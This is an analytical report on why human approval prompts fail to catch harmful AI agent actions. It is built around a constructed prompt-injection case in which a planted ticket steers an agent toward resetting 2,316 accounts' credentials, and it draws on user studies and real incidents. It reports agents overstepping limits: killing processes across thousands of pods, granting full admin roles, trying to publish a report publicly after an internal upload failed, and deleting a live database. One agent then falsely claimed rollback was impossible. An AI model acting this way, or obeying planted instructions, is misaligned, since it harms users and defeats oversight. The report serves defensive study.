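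About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, far more than in ordinary work, and the players knew it was a test. Both should have made them more suspicious than real users. The time limit had the opposite effect, as did the few-second freeze after each mistake, because players had to rush to make up the lost time. Wauters had also discussed the game on a programmers' forum, so the players were probably more technical than the public. The overall miss rate therefore doesn't apply to real approvals. The comparisons between commands are more reliable, because players judged all the commands under the same conditions.

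### Truncated and overloaded text

An agent asking to email a colleague might display only the opening, "Thanks for the draft. I have two small comments…" The rest probably contains just those comments, but the user is approving a message without seeing most of it. Truncation matters more in a shell command, because symbols such as `&&` and `;` let one line contain several commands, and the screen may show only the first.

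Displaying everything can also fail, because some users can't read code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a request to the coding agent Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex responded with a one-line script, which takes up about three lines when displayed. It checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message in case it didn't, made the replacement, and searched for the result. The only change to the file was from "hello" to "replaced". A programmer could work this out with some patience, but a user without that training could not.

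The same prompt included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who wanted to change only one word could approve a whole class of future edits with the same keystroke. The option's scope was also unclear, and even a user who had carefully decoded the script might have missed it.

### Tool names that don't express effects

A tool called `archive_thread` might only move a conversation out of the inbox, or it might also silence replies. The difference is minor, but the user can't learn it from the name. Because such names use ordinary words, a reader may not realise that anything is missing. "Update users" is the clearest phrase in the prompt for ticket 4417, but it omits that the call changes credentials.

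Yan notes that people have to judge consequences such as spending, deleting and publishing from technical names that don't express them, and that no central authority checks whether tools' names and descriptions match what the tools do. More information does help. Three people independently labelled 120 tools by type of action, using each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Their agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But they had written definitions and time to think. They also labelled the tools without running them, so a misleading description would have misled all three.

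Wallet users also found function names harder to understand than any other part of a request, including spending limits and expiry dates. Qin and Duan's respondents called names such as "permit" and "swapExactTokens" opaque or suitable only for developers.

Users can misunderstand parameters even when they are described in plain words. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, each as a short label under a large category heading. Felt, Ha and colleagues gave 302 Android users three multiple-choice questions each about what such permissions allowed (*Android Permissions*, 2012). Only eight (2.6 percent) got all three right, and 21 percent of the answers were fully correct.

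An answer counted as correct only if the respondent chose every correct option and no wrong one, but 53 percent of answers included at least one correct option. Many people therefore knew roughly what a permission concerned but not how much it allowed, which is also the administrator's problem with "Update users".

Paying attention to permissions helped only a little. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 18.6 percent for the rest. Familiarity with the app didn't help much either. In interviews, 25 other people tried to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average they described 39 percent correctly. Several said they understood all the words but not what the words meant for their phones.

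The category headings caused many of the errors. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 31.8 percent of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35.3 percent who knew it let the app place calls. In the interviews, one participant concluded from the heading "Personal Information" that an app allowed to read contacts could access his passwords. A short, friendly heading can mislead people who would have done better with only the specific label below it.

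The interviewers then asked whether the app could send text messages without its user's knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 people answered correctly, no better than guessing. Three of the four whose app had permission to send texts said that it couldn't. Eleven of the other 21 wrongly said that their app could, including a man with some experience of writing Android apps. He didn't know whether texting had its own permission or was covered by one of those listed. To rule out an effect, a user has to know which permissions exist besides the ones displayed, and Android had 134 in total.

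An administrator faces the same problem with a tool that manages users. The name doesn't show whether the tool can change recovery addresses, and the administrator could rule that out only by knowing that a separate tool does it. Android's labels weren't encoded or truncated and contained few technical terms, yet most people couldn't say what the labels allowed. Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings state what could go wrong instead of which resource an app may use.

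### What Bybit's signers could see

Companies sometimes require several people to approve the same action to guard against one person's mistakes. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, did this for an offline wallet that held customers' funds. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that every transaction from the wallet needed at least three signers. On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

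The signers worked with two displays. The first was the screen of their wallet software, Safe{Wallet}, which showed an ordinary transfer between the company's own wallets. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the security firm CertiK, he said afterwards that the screen had displayed the correct address and transaction data, and that the web address was genuine. But the attackers had altered the display, and the signers were approving a change to the program that ran the wallet, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

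The second display was on the Ledger, a small hardware device that holds the keys and does the signing. Zhou said he didn't check the transaction data there before he signed. Communications of the ACM reports that the signers in general didn't check it, and treats this as a failure to verify. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) emphasizes the display more. It concludes that the signers could not see what they were signing because of the altered screen and the limitations of blind signing, which means approving data that one can't interpret.

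These accounts imply different remedies. If the device displayed something a trained person could have recognised as wrong, Bybit needed stricter checking. If it displayed only data that nobody could interpret, checking the screen would have done little good, except perhaps for a signer who refused to approve anything unreadable. A company that moves money daily could hardly follow that rule unless its routine transfers were readable.

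Requiring three signatures didn't help, because each signer relied on the same false information. The signers also used the same cues as ordinary wallet users. In Qin and Duan's survey, 64 percent of respondents mainly trusted familiar interfaces or well-known brands, while 32 percent relied on verifiable contract data.

The prompt for ticket 4417 has a similar structure, though nobody has tampered with the administrator's screen. The filter and the encoded value determine what will happen, but the administrator can't interpret them and so can't use them to check the readable phrase beside them. A colleague asked for a second opinion would see the same prompt.

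## Consequences that the proposed call does not show

If the prompt for ticket 4417 showed in full that the agent would set new passwords and recovery addresses on 2,316 accounts, most administrators would refuse, because a single ticket can't justify a firm-wide reset. But if the call named only one account, belonging to a colleague who had asked for a new password, the administrator could read every word and still not know whether the reset would sign the colleague out, or whether some program also logs in with that account.

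A call specifies a change, but the effects of that change depend on the state of the system when the call runs, what the agent did earlier, and what people and programs do afterwards.

### The same command in different circumstances

A command's text may not show which database it will reach, because developers often keep the address in a settings file. A command that harmlessly clears a test database can ruin a business if it reaches the production database, which holds the real records. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that confused the two. Backups restored only part of the lost data.

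The internet company Cloudflare had a similar mix-up without any AI. According to Jones, in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, engineers were replacing the credentials that R2, the company's file storage service, uses to reach its own storage systems. They ran two commands to install the new credentials, but both lacked the parameter `--env production`, so the tool installed them in its default environment, a development copy. The production service was still using the old credentials when the engineers deleted them. For 67 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35 percent of reads failed.

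Those commands were in plain text and shown in full, but a reader could have spotted the missing parameter only by knowing the tool's default. The engineers left it out again while trying to end the outage. Deleting the old credentials was also a normal step, and would have been safe if production had switched to the new ones, but the engineers could not directly see which credentials production was using.

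The damage also took time to appear. The engineers deleted the credentials at 20:37, but the first signs of trouble came at 21:38 because the deletion had to spread through the storage systems. Anyone who checked half an hour after the deletion would have found everything working. The failure then affected services that the commands didn't mention, including image uploads, live video and customers' access to past invoices.

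### What the mass credential change would do

Employees wouldn't all lose access at once after a password reset. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, an access token lets a signed-in person use an application for about an hour, and a refresh token then obtains the next access token without asking for a password. According to Microsoft's refresh token documentation, an administrator who resets a password in the Azure portal cancels only the refresh tokens the user obtained with a password. A reset in the Entra admin center also cancels some obtained another way, such as with a security key.

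If the firm used such a system, some people would keep working, some would lose access within the hour, and others would discover the problem when they next tried to log in. The first complaints might look like a few forgotten passwords. The administrator who approved the call may be one of the 14 whose accounts it changed, and could lose access while investigating.

The attacker may have chosen the new passwords, in which case they could log in. The recovery addresses matter more in the long run. They can receive reset links, and under guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, whoever enters a code sent to a recovery address can also add new ways of logging in, such as an authenticator app on their own phone. The attacker would then no longer need the password or the recovery address.

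NIST requires two safeguards that could limit this. The system must confirm a new recovery address by sending it a code that the account holder has to enter. It must also notify the account holder of any recovery, and if the only notification address is the one that received the recovery code, it must also send a letter. The prompt doesn't show whether the firm's system applies these safeguards when an administrator's tool changes addresses in bulk.

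The call in the example could also stop programs that log in with the old passwords. If the firm's nightly backup uses an account that an employee set up years ago, the backup would fail that night, and perhaps nobody would notice until they needed it. To help administrators avoid such surprises, AWS records when each access key was last used. Even if the record shows no use, a guide from the security company Tenable recommends deactivating an old key before deleting it. Any forgotten program that still needs the key will then stop, and the administrator can reactivate the key. The call overwrites the old passwords, so the administrator cannot restore them this way.

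### Why restoring the old values may not end the attack

Entra ID's recovery feature, still in preview, returns changed accounts to an earlier state. Microsoft lists more than 30 items that the feature restores for a user, including job title and mobile number, but not the password. According to Nexetic's *Entra ID Backup*, a help page from a company that sells backups, no vendor can restore passwords because Microsoft doesn't expose them to anyone. The firm would have to correct the recovery addresses and then issue 2,316 new passwords, because otherwise the reset links would go to the attacker.

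Entra ID makes these backups once a day and keeps them for up to five days, according to Entra Diff (2026), a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. A firm that discovered the attack a week later could no longer use them. Deleting accounts would have been easier to undo than changing them, because a deleted account keeps all its properties and can be restored for 30 days, whereas a change overwrites the old value (Entra Diff, *Recoverability Overview*, 2026).

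Restoring the right values may still leave the intruder logged in. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, notes that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token, which by default expires after an hour. Refresh tokens last 90 days in most applications, and each use yields a new one. Microsoft's documentation shows that if the intruder has registered a security key and signed in with it, the resulting browser session with Entra ID stays active after every kind of password reset listed there.

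Applications can also keep their own sessions. According to Microsoft's instructions for cutting off a user's access, Entra ID can't directly end these sessions, and an application might never check back with Entra ID while its session remains valid. The intruder could also have used an employee's account to let an outside application read that employee's mail. The recovery feature doesn't cover permissions that individual users grant, so the application could still have access after the recovery.

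Microsoft therefore tells administrators to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. CISA warns that revoking refresh tokens may disrupt operations, because everyone affected has to log in again. Repairing 2,316 accounts this way would lock out many of the same people a second time.

### What anyone could know before approving

The administrator could know some of these consequences in advance. Others are recorded only in the system, and some are beyond prediction.

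| Who could know | What they could know about the call |
|---|---|
| The administrator | That nobody ordered a firm-wide reset, and that a recovery address controls access to an account |
| Only the system | Which accounts match the filter, who is signed in, when each credential was last used, and the current recovery addresses |
| Nobody | What the intruder will read first, how soon someone will notice, and how every connected program will react |

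Some facts can move from one row to another. After its outage, Cloudflare began logging part of the identifier of the credential that R2 uses. Engineers previously had to infer which credential was in use, but now they can look it up, and they must do so before they delete an old one.

Other effects surprise even the people who run the system. In April 2025 Microsoft found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens by mistake, and cancelled those tokens as a precaution. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation that the cancellation inadvertently set off alerts about compromised credentials. The newsletter writer's own account was blocked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported mass lockouts at various organisations. An administrator could not have foreseen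 this from an approval prompt, though someone who traced every connection between token cancellation and the alert system might have.

The missing facts matter most for calls much smaller than the one for ticket 4417. In these smaller calls, the only difference between a routine password reset and an account takeover can be who reads mail at one address.

### Violations that only earlier steps reveal

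Hossain and colleagues distinguish two ways a proposed action can break a user's restrictions. A local violation is visible in the call itself, such as a proposed payment to a recipient the user has prohibited. A cumulative violation is visible only when the call is considered together with earlier steps.

One paper's main example, also used in an experiment on approval displays, involves an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. Its user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". A note from a vendor contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and allowed the agent to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. But the email would contain the raw invoice data that the user said must not be sent.

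Asking the user to approve each action separately wouldn't reliably help. When the agent copies the rows, nothing has left the company, so the copy looks like ordinary preparation. When the agent proposes the email, the copying has already happened. The user could open the attachment and recognise the rows, but would need a reason to look. To recognise the problem from the prompt, the user would need to see a record of where the file's contents came from beside their own original words.

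The mass credential change is a local but opaque violation. Decoding the call and counting its targets would expose it. An attacker could make it harder to see by having the agent reset one account at a time. Each approval prompt would then look like ordinary helpdesk work, and only someone counting the resets would see how many accounts were affected. But each call would still replace a recovery address, so an administrator who could read that parameter and knew what it meant would have grounds to refuse the first call.

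### Too many targets and too much privilege

Agents can propose harmful actions even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes two cases of overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, from its own staff's use of Claude Code. The automatic reviewer blocked both actions.

In one long-running session, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models at the time. Stopping a process is routine, and stopping processes across two thousand pods could be a sensible clean-up if they were all idle. This command was dangerous because it affected so many machines and they were running other people's work. The cluster's current state would have shown that work, but a user reading the command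 might not think to check it.

In the other case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role (a named bundle of permissions) that gives full administrative control of the whole cloud account. To notice the mismatch, the user has to know which permissions the role includes, which may not be clear from its name. Granting the role also does no immediate harm, but harm can follow if the person who receives it makes a mistake or an intruder takes over their account. An administrator can withdraw the role, but that doesn't undo anything done with it in the meantime.

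Anthropic picked these cases to show its reviewer working, and doesn't report how common such proposals are or what the commands looked like. The cases show that an agent can turn a modest request into a far larger action without anyone directing it to, but we can't tell from them whether a careful person would have refused the proposals.

### How practitioners judge what they cannot see

For *Let the Agent Do It*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, between June and August 2026 and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. They used the findings to design a survey, which had 115 respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented. The results are also self-reported, so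 they don't measure how well anyone's judgements turned out.

Almost half the interviewees said they understood their agents only partly or not at all, while 73 percent of survey respondents claimed full understanding. Interview and survey answers aren't directly comparable, and people tend to overrate their own understanding. Even so, 62.6 percent of the survey respondents doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

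People mostly work out what an agent does after it has acted. In the survey, 73.9 percent said they reviewed its changes by hand and 67 percent said they read its logs or displayed reasoning. This works for code, because a developer can inspect an edit and reverse it. It would not protect the administrator, who would read about the new recovery addresses after the attacker had begun to use them.

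Practitioners rely on rules of thumb about scope when deciding whether to approve an action. Of the respondents, 98.1 percent were more willing to allow read-only access, 81.3 percent were more willing when the access had clear bounds, and 56.1 percent would never let an agent act with full control of the machine. These rules would have helped with the cloud role, provided the prompt spelled out what the role allowed. They offer less protection in the invoice case. Two-thirds of respondents were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task, but emailing a report to the auditor does fit it.

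An agent's permissions can also allow more than the user intends. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects as well, which its permissions allowed.

Practitioners also care whether they can undo an action. One interviewee, wary of deletions, relied on backups and on Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files. *Let the Agent Do It* recommends that prompts state whether and how the user can reverse an action, and give stronger warnings when reversal is hard.

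The type of action is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. In the survey, 69.2 percent were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, which is sensible if no copy exists. But in Entra ID, an administrator can restore a deleted account for 30 days and cannot restore an overwritten password. A prompt that labelled deletions "irreversible" and updates "reversible" would be wrong in both cases. The partial recovery that Antipov reported shows that even when a backup exists, users can't tell how much can be restored until someone knows what it contains. An accurate label would have to be based on the system's state at the time and include any deadline for undoing the change.

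### What a refusal rules out

When a user refuses a call, the agent still has the task and may look for another way to finish it. This is often useful, because an agent that can't read a file of passwords may find it can do the job without them. But another route can also lead to the outcome the user wanted to prevent.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. *Let the Agent Do It* points out that this doesn't prove the agent bypassed its permissions. It recommends that tools let users choose whether to refuse only one action, such as reading a password file, or every action that depends on having the password.

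An alternative can be worse than the original plan. In a third case from Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. No one had refused the original upload, but an agent trying to get around a refusal could make the same kind of choice.

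If the administrator refuses the call for ticket 4417, the planted text remains in the agent's context. The agent might then propose the same change for one department, or for one account at a time, and each new request would look more like normal work than the last. To stop the attack, the administrator would have to end the session and remove the ticket, but the approval prompt doesn't show that either step is necessary.

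## How trust in the agent and expertise affect judgement

If the attacker behind ticket 4417 had emailed the administrator to request new recovery addresses on 2,316 accounts, the administrator would almost certainly have refused. The agent requests the same change, but the administrator started the agent a few minutes earlier and wants it to finish the job.

### Why people judge a delegate differently

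*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that people wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but once they have handed a task to an agent, they wonder whether it is done. An attacker's request also reaches the user in the agent's usual fluent style, without the odd sender or clumsy wording that can give away a phishing email. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues didn't test it, because nobody in their study received the same deception as an ordinary email.

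Some of this trust is reasonable, because checking every action would cancel the benefit of delegating. But an agent's success with fifty ordinary tickets is poor evidence that it will correctly handle one written by an attacker.

Automation bias, which psychologists studied long before language models existed, is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions and to discount information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error: following a wrong suggestion (commission) and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it (omission). The administrator would make a commission error by approving the call for ticket 4417, and an omission error by assuming that a dangerous call would have come with a warning.

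The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Approval prompts also make accepting easier than checking, since accepting takes one keystroke and checking a filter means opening another program.

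### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or comparing taxi fares. The researchers had planted an attack in every task. Hidden text in a CV inflated the applicant's qualifications, and a doctored tool description made the agent add ten dollars to a competitor's fare. The mail agent sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the evidence.

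Each participant saw one of three warnings. A questionnaire later asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Participants | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|
| A notice shown once, at the start | 183 | 8.6% |
| An icon and reminder beside every reply | 60 | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 60 | 25.0% |

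Far fewer participants could also describe how the attack worked. They did so 2.7 percent of the time with the opening notice and 17.2 percent with the interrupting alert.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but it matches their counts only as a share of task sessions. The 183 people in the first row completed 549 sessions, and 47 of 549 is 8.6 percent. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed something at least once. The paper's methods section also describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60, so the differences between warnings are less certain than they look.

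Even so, participants still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the sessions with the interrupting alert, even though it appeared because something looked suspicious. The alert helped most on tasks that were easy to check. The share of participants who noticed something rose from 6.3 to 40 percent for cover letters and from 9.8 to 50 percent for web searches. Travel bookings and email took more work to check, and the share rose only from 7.9 to 15 percent for travel bookings and from 9.3 to 15 percent for email.

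A low detection rate doesn't always mean that people were gullible. In the cover-letter task, the attack left a visible trace, the German spelling "Universität". But people reading the doctored CV couldn't see the hidden text, and catching the inflated fare required looking up the competitor's price. Participants reported only afterwards what they had noticed, so some may have forgotten a passing doubt. Others may have answered "unsure" because of something harmless. Every task contained an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate to compare with these figures.

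Most of the tasks also asked people to judge content, such as a letter, a ranking or a medical report, rather than to allow or refuse a tool call. A secretary task came closest to an approval prompt. In it, the agent copied "recent heart surgery" from a health appointment into the special requests of a flight booking, and a user could have read that parameter and seen that it didn't belong. The 8.6 percent therefore doesn't show that users approve 91.4 percent of harmful actions.

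### Confidence, trust and six ways to miss an attack

Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants said they were confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output, and about as many said they often double-checked it. Neither answer did much to predict whether they noticed something during the tasks. The less confident noticed something in 8.9 percent of sessions and the more confident in 8.0 percent. The rate was 8.2 percent for people who rarely double-checked and 8.3 percent for those who often did. The confidence question covered errors and unexpected behaviour in general, and people may be good at catching ordinary mistakes but not planted ones. But Qin and Duan's wallet users were also no less confident about dangerous requests than about harmless ones, so an approver's confidence seems to be a poor guide.

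The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Participants who put little trust in the agent's work on a task noticed something 23.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent for the rest. But they answered both questions after the task, and anyone who had just noticed something strange would naturally report less trust. In one of the paper's analyses, trust measured beforehand made almost no difference (8.2 versus 8.3 percent). In another, the 85 people who noticed something were slightly less trusting beforehand, at 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96.

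Li and colleagues used participants' comments to derive six patterns of thinking that lead users to miss attacks. The right-hand column applies these patterns to the constructed example.

| Pattern | What the user does | What the administrator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on the job, with no attention left for danger | Think only about how many tickets remain |
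| Partial verification | Checks the first few results and trusts the rest | Look up the first three accounts the agent changes, then stop |
| Utility override | Accepts a known risk because the agent is so useful | Worry about the agent's access, but keep it to save time |
| Transparency preference | Takes a warning as a sign of a well-made system | Feel safer because the agent asks at all |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that works well is also safe | Trust the call because earlier resets were correct |
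| Vigilance degradation | Checks less after good experiences | Stop opening tickets before approving |

The last pattern combines habituation with what the user infers from the agent's good record. Li and colleagues also argue that the patterns reinforce one another, starting with users' delight at how useful the agent is and ending with users leaving all judgement to it. They support this sequence with quotations but didn't measure it. One participant might have become less careful without ever being delighted.

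Transparency preference matters most for approval prompts because it suggests that a safety feature can reduce caution. Participants who missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted AI systems more, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### Whether experts do worse

Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which professionals notice attacks less often than other users. They suggest that experts check the quality of an agent's output but assume that its process was sound. The professionals were the 119 participants in IT and technical jobs, and nothing indicates that they specialized in security.

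| Warning | Professionals who noticed | Other users who noticed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening notice | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) | 2.8 points |
| Reminder | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) | 3.1 points |
| Interrupting alert | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) | 4.3 points |

Professionals did slightly worse in every row, but the paper gives no significance test for these differences. The percentages correspond to 44 of 357 sessions for professionals and 84 of 552 for everyone else. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. That estimate treats one person's three sessions as unrelated, which makes the gap look more reliable than it is.

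The two groups also did a different mix of tasks. Li and colleagues gave the medical report and the two coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so professionals probably faced them more often. In the medical task, participants noticed something only 7.3 percent of the time. Professionals still did worse than other users on the same task, at 0 percent against 8.1 percent on one coding task and 9.1 percent against 13.5 percent on the other. But Li and colleagues don't say how many people these percentages represent, so a few answers could account for the difference.

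The result for education is statistically stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for everyone else. But a degree isn't expertise in the task, and the uneven allocation of tasks may have affected this comparison too. The data give a company little reason to assume that its technical staff will catch what others miss, though they don't establish that experts do worse.

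Experience seems to help more when it relates directly to what a person is judging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. The very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones in these cases, but they still got over half of them wrong.

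*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, also found that more training offered strong protection, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. Cadets also differ from the public in age and in how they were selected, so training may not explain the whole gap. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have seen both experts and novices relax their monitoring of reliable machines.

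Experts can also err by rejecting good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which they tended to do this, while novices tended to follow bad advice. Both the cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An expert might therefore have a lower unsafe approval rate than a novice simply because they refuse more actions of every kind, and the legitimate approval rate is needed to detect this.

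To judge the action in ticket 4417, it helps to know how much a recovery address controls. An experienced identity administrator knows this, but a good programmer may not. Even the administrator can't apply that knowledge to a prompt that reads "Update users", because it doesn't mention the recovery address.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A user can watch the agent work instead of deciding on each call. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The manipulation came from the website, and nobody had hijacked the agent.

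Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves on specially built shopping, video and social media sites. They also watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks through web pages, doing eight other tasks. Each site contained one dark pattern. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play and objected by skipping ahead.

Participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising the agent than when working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4, and less often in 2. The paper says supervision helped in 14, which seems to count the ties as improvements. Avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent for pre-ticked boxes and from 45 to 82 percent for confusingly worded questions. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people or fewer. Operator stopped to ask for confirmation in both tasks when the researchers tested it without supervision,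 so the agent's behaviour may explain part of the increase.

Supervisors avoided more manipulation but noticed less of it. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, because participants focused on the path the agent had chosen. After the agent picked a product, one participant "did not even see other ones". Two others inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened.

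The screen added to participants' workload by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed that it had picked the cheapest item, the kind of charitable guess an attacker could exploit.

People could avoid traps without noticing them because they often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a sensible rule for someone who can't follow every detail, but it works only if the person knows clearly what the agent should do. The administrator may not know which calls a given ticket requires. The rule may also stop harmless work, but the study couldn't measure how often because every site had a dark pattern.

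Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before it placed an order. This is much more encouraging than Anthropic's result, in which testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. However, these participants faced few such requests during a video call of about an hour with researchers. Purchases are also easy to understand, and several participants said they wanted to make decisions about money themselves.

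### What training can change

Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator", in which people face staged attacks and learn from their mistakes. They report that over 90 percent of the participants who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. The paper's introduction applies this figure to "deceived users", but it covers only people who noticed an attack. Those who missed the attacks needed the lesson more, and many of them trusted AI systems more afterwards than before.

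Participants may not be as careful as they said they intended to be. Saying this is easy, and they had good reason to say it to researchers who were asking about security. In the same study, people who said they often double-checked AI output were no better at noticing the attacks.

In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) tested a university class that taught students to look for specific risks rather than just be cautious. Skills are add-ons that give an agent written instructions and settings, sometimes with a small program attached. Students inspected three skills, each with a harmless program and a risk elsewhere in the skill. One skill, meant to reduce confirmations during routine maintenance, told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. Installing it would have removed some of the prompts that protect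 the user.

The students carefully checked the program's code, which they knew how to review, but not the rest of the skill. When they found nothing wrong with the code, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. After the class, their average rating of their own ability to decide what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5. Six of the 11 respondents said that a reviewer has to consider how the agent will behave as well as what the code does. Wen and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of confidence, not learning. They didn't collect the students' worksheets as data, so nobody can tell whether the students' decisions improved.

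Phishing researchers can observe later behaviour, because many employers send staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such campaigns that reached 19,341 employees of a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked immediately saw a short lesson. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a lesson made the next click between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely.

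Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking and coming to no harm. Hydari and colleagues suspect that harmless mistakes embolden people. Employees who engaged with the lesson page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. The effect also varied with the lesson's content. It largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails, and was slightly worse when the page marked up the clues in the fake email.

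*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) had a better result. During a year of simulated phishing with immediate feedback, employees' susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. The monthly rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to a low of 2.8 percent in August, and averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. The two findings can both be true, because regular tests may keep a whole workforce more alert even if the lesson does little for the people who have just clicked.

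Staged attacks on agent users might work in the same way, but people may learn to recognise particular tricks rather than the general danger. In the university's campaigns, a past click predicted the next one more strongly when the two emails used similar forms of persuasion. An administrator who had practised on doctored CVs might still approve a harmful credential change. It might be more useful for administrators to practise one concrete step, such as checking how many accounts a call will change before approving it. To test whether the practice worked, the firm would have to plant harmful calls among ordinary ones some weeks later and count how many of each the administrators approved.

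## How to work out and state what an action will do

Before the prompt appears, software can count the accounts a call will change, so the administrator doesn't have to remember to check. It can also fill in most of what the prompt for ticket 4417 leaves out. The aim is to produce a consequence statement, a plain sentence describing what will be different if the action runs. Producing one from a raw tool call takes about ten steps, and any of them can fail. When one does, the prompt should show what is missing, because users may otherwise assume there is nothing to report.

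### Why the agent shouldn't write the statement

The agent could write a consequence statement itself, and it would read well. But the prompt exists to check the agent, and an attacker who has steered the agent into proposing a call may also have shaped its description of that call. Attackers have influenced the text of approval prompts in deployed agents, according to Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*

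Agents also give false descriptions when nobody is attacking them. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approval systems, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent then told its user that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

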